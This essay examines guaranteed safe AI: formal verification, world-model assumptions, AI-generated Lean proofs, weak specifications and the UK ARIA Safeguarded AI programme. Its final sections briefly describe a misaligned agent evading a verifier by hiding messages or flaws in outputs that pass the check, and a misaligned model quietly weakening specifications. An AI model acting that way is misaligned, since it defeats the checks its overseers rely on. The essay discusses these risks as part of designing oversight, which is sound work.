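Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a software-testing tool that about a million developers use, likes formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check programs. But he argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that its advocates overstate what it can do for AI. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also round numbers, so a proof that treats the parameters as exact would describe a different system from the one that runs.

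Defenders can answer that they don't need to prove anything about the parameters. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2025 defence of the approach, the AI's outputs must pass through the verifier before they affect the world. This is a good answer when the output is a simple action, such as paying a refund of a certain size. It is weaker when the output is a letter, because no present model can calculate the letter's effect on the reader.

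It also doesn't help when a neural network has to control something directly, such as a power grid. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a UK research programme she directs, Ammann suggests using certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy in a system with friction. If every action the network can take makes this quantity fall, the system must settle down, and an engineer can verify this without understanding how the network chooses. AI can search for the function while a small, trusted program checks it. Such certificates are better suited to proving that a physical system is stable than to proving that a letter is honest.

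### A valid proof that fails

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody has to show that the model matches reality. Andrew Dickson, a critic whom *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes at length, cites the lander that took NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs would not stop the onboard software from running as designed, but they had no guarantee that the craft would land safely.

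The same thing could happen at the charity. Suppose its verifier relies on three statements:

1. The gate sends an email containing bank details only if every address on it belongs to the charity.
2. Only people who can open the mailboxes at those addresses receive the email.
3. Only staff can open the charity's mailboxes.

It follows that only staff receive bank details. The logic is valid, and an expert could verify every line of the gate's program. But two years ago a treasurer who has since left set the finance mailbox to forward everything to a personal account. When the agent sends bank details to the finance office, the gate correctly allows it, and a copy goes to an outsider.

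The proof is still valid, because it never established that statement 2 was true. The world model included mailboxes but left out forwarding. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* offers three defences that would help the charity to different extents. The most important is cautious over-approximation. A world model doesn't have to predict an exact temperature if it can correctly predict that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Similarly, the charity's model could assume that any mailbox might forward to anyone unless the server forbids forwarding. The verifier would then be unable to complete the proof, and the charity would learn that it has to switch forwarding off. This works well for uncertainties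 that someone has thought of, but if nobody remembers that forwarding exists, the model won't include a cautious assumption about it.

Another defence is that a short guarantee can be enough when a reliable backup exists. This responds to Dickson's complaint that such guarantees will at best cover short periods. In one design, the verifier checks only whether the backup could still bring the system back to safety after the next couple of steps. If it could not, the backup takes over immediately. This suits a power grid, where operators can often correct a disturbance before it does damage, better than email, where nobody can recover a message that an outsider has read. The charity could check its forwarding settings before every email, but again only if it knew that forwarding was a danger.

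The last defence is runtime monitoring. If the monitor detected a copy leaving for an address that the world model had ruled out, it could stop the agent at once. Unlike the other defences, this one could catch an omission that nobody had foreseen. But the first leak would already have happened, and the monitor would miss it if it checked only the agent's outbox and not the mail server.

A more general defence is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and guaranteed safe AI at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because an auditor who read the charity's three statements might well ask about forwarding, whereas nobody can read a list of a trained model's assumptions.

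### Facts that nobody knows

A world model may also need facts that scientists don't have. Two of Dalrymple's co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had earlier proposed that machines that make DNA should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He says about 40% of human RNA is still unknown, and scientists recently discovered RNA that assembles itself into rectangles in the gut, for reasons nobody understands.

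*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a safety check could work without predicting what a virus would do to a patient. The check could compare each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells to determine whether any pair could help the virus get inside. If none could, the virus could not infect anyone. Because the check is cautious, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.

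This reduction of the problem is clever, but the same essay admits that a full defence built on it is too hard for current technology. The reduction also covers only one route to harm, since a DNA sequence can be dangerous without belonging to a virus, for example if it lets bacteria produce a toxin. A regulator could more realistically ask for a machine that provably refuses to make listed pathogens, one of the nearer-term applications that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. That guarantee would not cover pathogens missing from the list.

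The essay recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and not for problems that depend on what individual people do. It also calls the approach unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. The approach could therefore suit the charity's refunds and file access, but it would not suit its thank-you letters.

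### What AI has done to the cost of proofs

Formal verification used to be rare mainly because experts had to write the proofs by hand. AI has removed much of that obstacle in about a year.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. They called this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a model writes unproven code from an informal description. At least one model succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof. The figures were 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where the model had to write more of the proof itself.

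Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that by May 2026, an agent running GPT-5.4 could solve 95% of 423 Lean tasks from the same benchmark. The agent could call the model up to 50 times per task and revise its work when Lean rejected it. That feedback appears to matter a great deal. *Eureka* (2026) reports that on VERINA, another set of Lean tasks, agents that use Lean's feedback prove at least 84.7%, while general-purpose models without it prove less than 20%, even with 128 attempts. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) described agents that had proved every theorem in another benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each.

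Mathematicians have seen the same change on a larger scale. In August 2026, Claude agents produced a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. On September 8, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine reports that Lean has checked this proof too.

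Results like these weaken the objection that proofs about AI systems would be too long for anyone to write. But they don't help when the statement to be proved is false. If a trained agent leaks the donor list in response to one strange email in a trillion, no amount of computing power will produce a proof that it never does.

The program that checks the proofs can also be wrong. Shortly after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean that let it accept a very short, false "proof" of the same theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) says the bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1 and is fixed in the next version. Anthropic's theorem is not in doubt, but an institution that relies on a proof about safety could reasonably have a second, independently written program check it.

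### Proofs of the wrong statement

Making proofs easier to produce helps only if the specification is right. This was hardly a concern in the Fermat project. According to Anthropic, humans wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the theorem. Mathematicians have agreed for centuries that it means no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. The statement was short and clear, although the proof was enormous. A proof about the charity's gate could be quite short, but nobody has written down exactly what counts as an improper disclosure, including hints about what the neighbours gave.

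A weak specification can make a proof almost worthless. Suppose the charity specifies only that its refund program must never refund more than the original gift. A program that always refunds nothing meets this specification, and a verifier will certify it. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a program should return the largest number in a list but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. The program returns 0 for a list containing 5, 3 and 7, and still passes.

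To see how common such gaps are, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt another team's system for writing verified programs and ran it on simple coding problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the resulting programs on one benchmark. But in 94.7% of the accepted programs, the main file contained no condition that the result had to satisfy, and only 1.9% had a proof that referred to a separate specification. They caution that a proof can still be meaningful without such a reference, which the original system never required. They object to reporting 99.1% as a measure of correctness.

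They then tested their own system, which rejects any program whose proof doesn't refer to its specification. Between 11% and 15% of the programs it verified still failed hidden tests. If the tests and the software tools were sound, those programs met their specifications but did not correctly solve the problem.

Bursuc and colleagues found something similar when they read a sample of successful solutions. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from other sources. The models had solved these tasks without cheating, but the tasks differed from what the researchers had meant to set. Easy specifications could also inflate partial scores, so *Vero* (2026), a test of whether agents can verify whole software projects, counts only complete solutions.

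AI can also help write specifications. A model could suggest cases that the charity's rule handles badly, such as a couple who share a bank account and have since divorced. Someone at the charity would still have to decide whether each may see the other's gifts. Proving that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification matches what people want. Ammann therefore expects that as proofs become easier, trust will rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will need to audit carefully.

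### A research programme changes direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has been trying to put these ideas into practice. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, who was lead author on the original proposal, and is due to end in late 2027. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would persuade governments to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

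In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI models. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple as saying he now expected commercial developers to produce many of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for those models to tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids, though the first-round projects continue.

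Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who remains as technical adviser. In her May 2026 plan, she acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, mainly by helping people write secure software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is inviting further proposals, with awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

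ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, not to a failure of guaranteed safe AI. But the programme has moved towards proofs about software, where the critics thought formal verification worked best. The more ambitious claim, that a verifier can bound the harm a powerful AI system does in the physical world, will now be tested less than Dalrymple had planned.

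### What a proof could offer each institution

For a narrow prohibition, a proof about the charity's gate protects better than training, because a fraudster who persuades the agent still can't get past the gate. Ammann cites HACMS, a US military research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Unlike a record of clean tests, a proof about the gate also remains valid when the developer replaces the model.

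An auditor would still need to know that the running program is the one the proof covers. Dickson doubts that anyone could confirm this without intensive access to the machine. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware. These could work for a small gate on the charity's own server but would be harder to arrange for a commercial service that the charity uses over the internet.

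An insurer who wants a bound on leaks would get one that depends on how often the world model is wrong. An institution that rejects statistical evidence about trained models on principle would also have to reject statistical evidence of the world model's error rate. If it accepts such evidence, it can compare the two methods case by case. Proof will often be the better method for refunds and file access, where the assumptions are few and easy to test, but it is of little use for letters.

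Guaranteed safe AI tries to make any hidden objective harmless by checking everything the agent does. It would not give a worried regulator evidence that the agent has no such objective. An agent could try to evade the check by hiding a message or a flaw in an output that passes it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes proving that the agent's answer is the only correct one, so that the agent can choose only whether to give it. That would work for the amount of a refund, but not for a thank-you letter, which has thousands of acceptable versions.

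Proof-based methods also depend on training more than the contrast between the two suggests. Ammann writes that how much AI can help with formal methods depends on how aligned and reliable the models are. A sound checker will reject a bad proof no matter which model wrote it, but it will not reject a plausible specification that a misaligned model has made slightly too weak. People would have to notice that weakness themselves.
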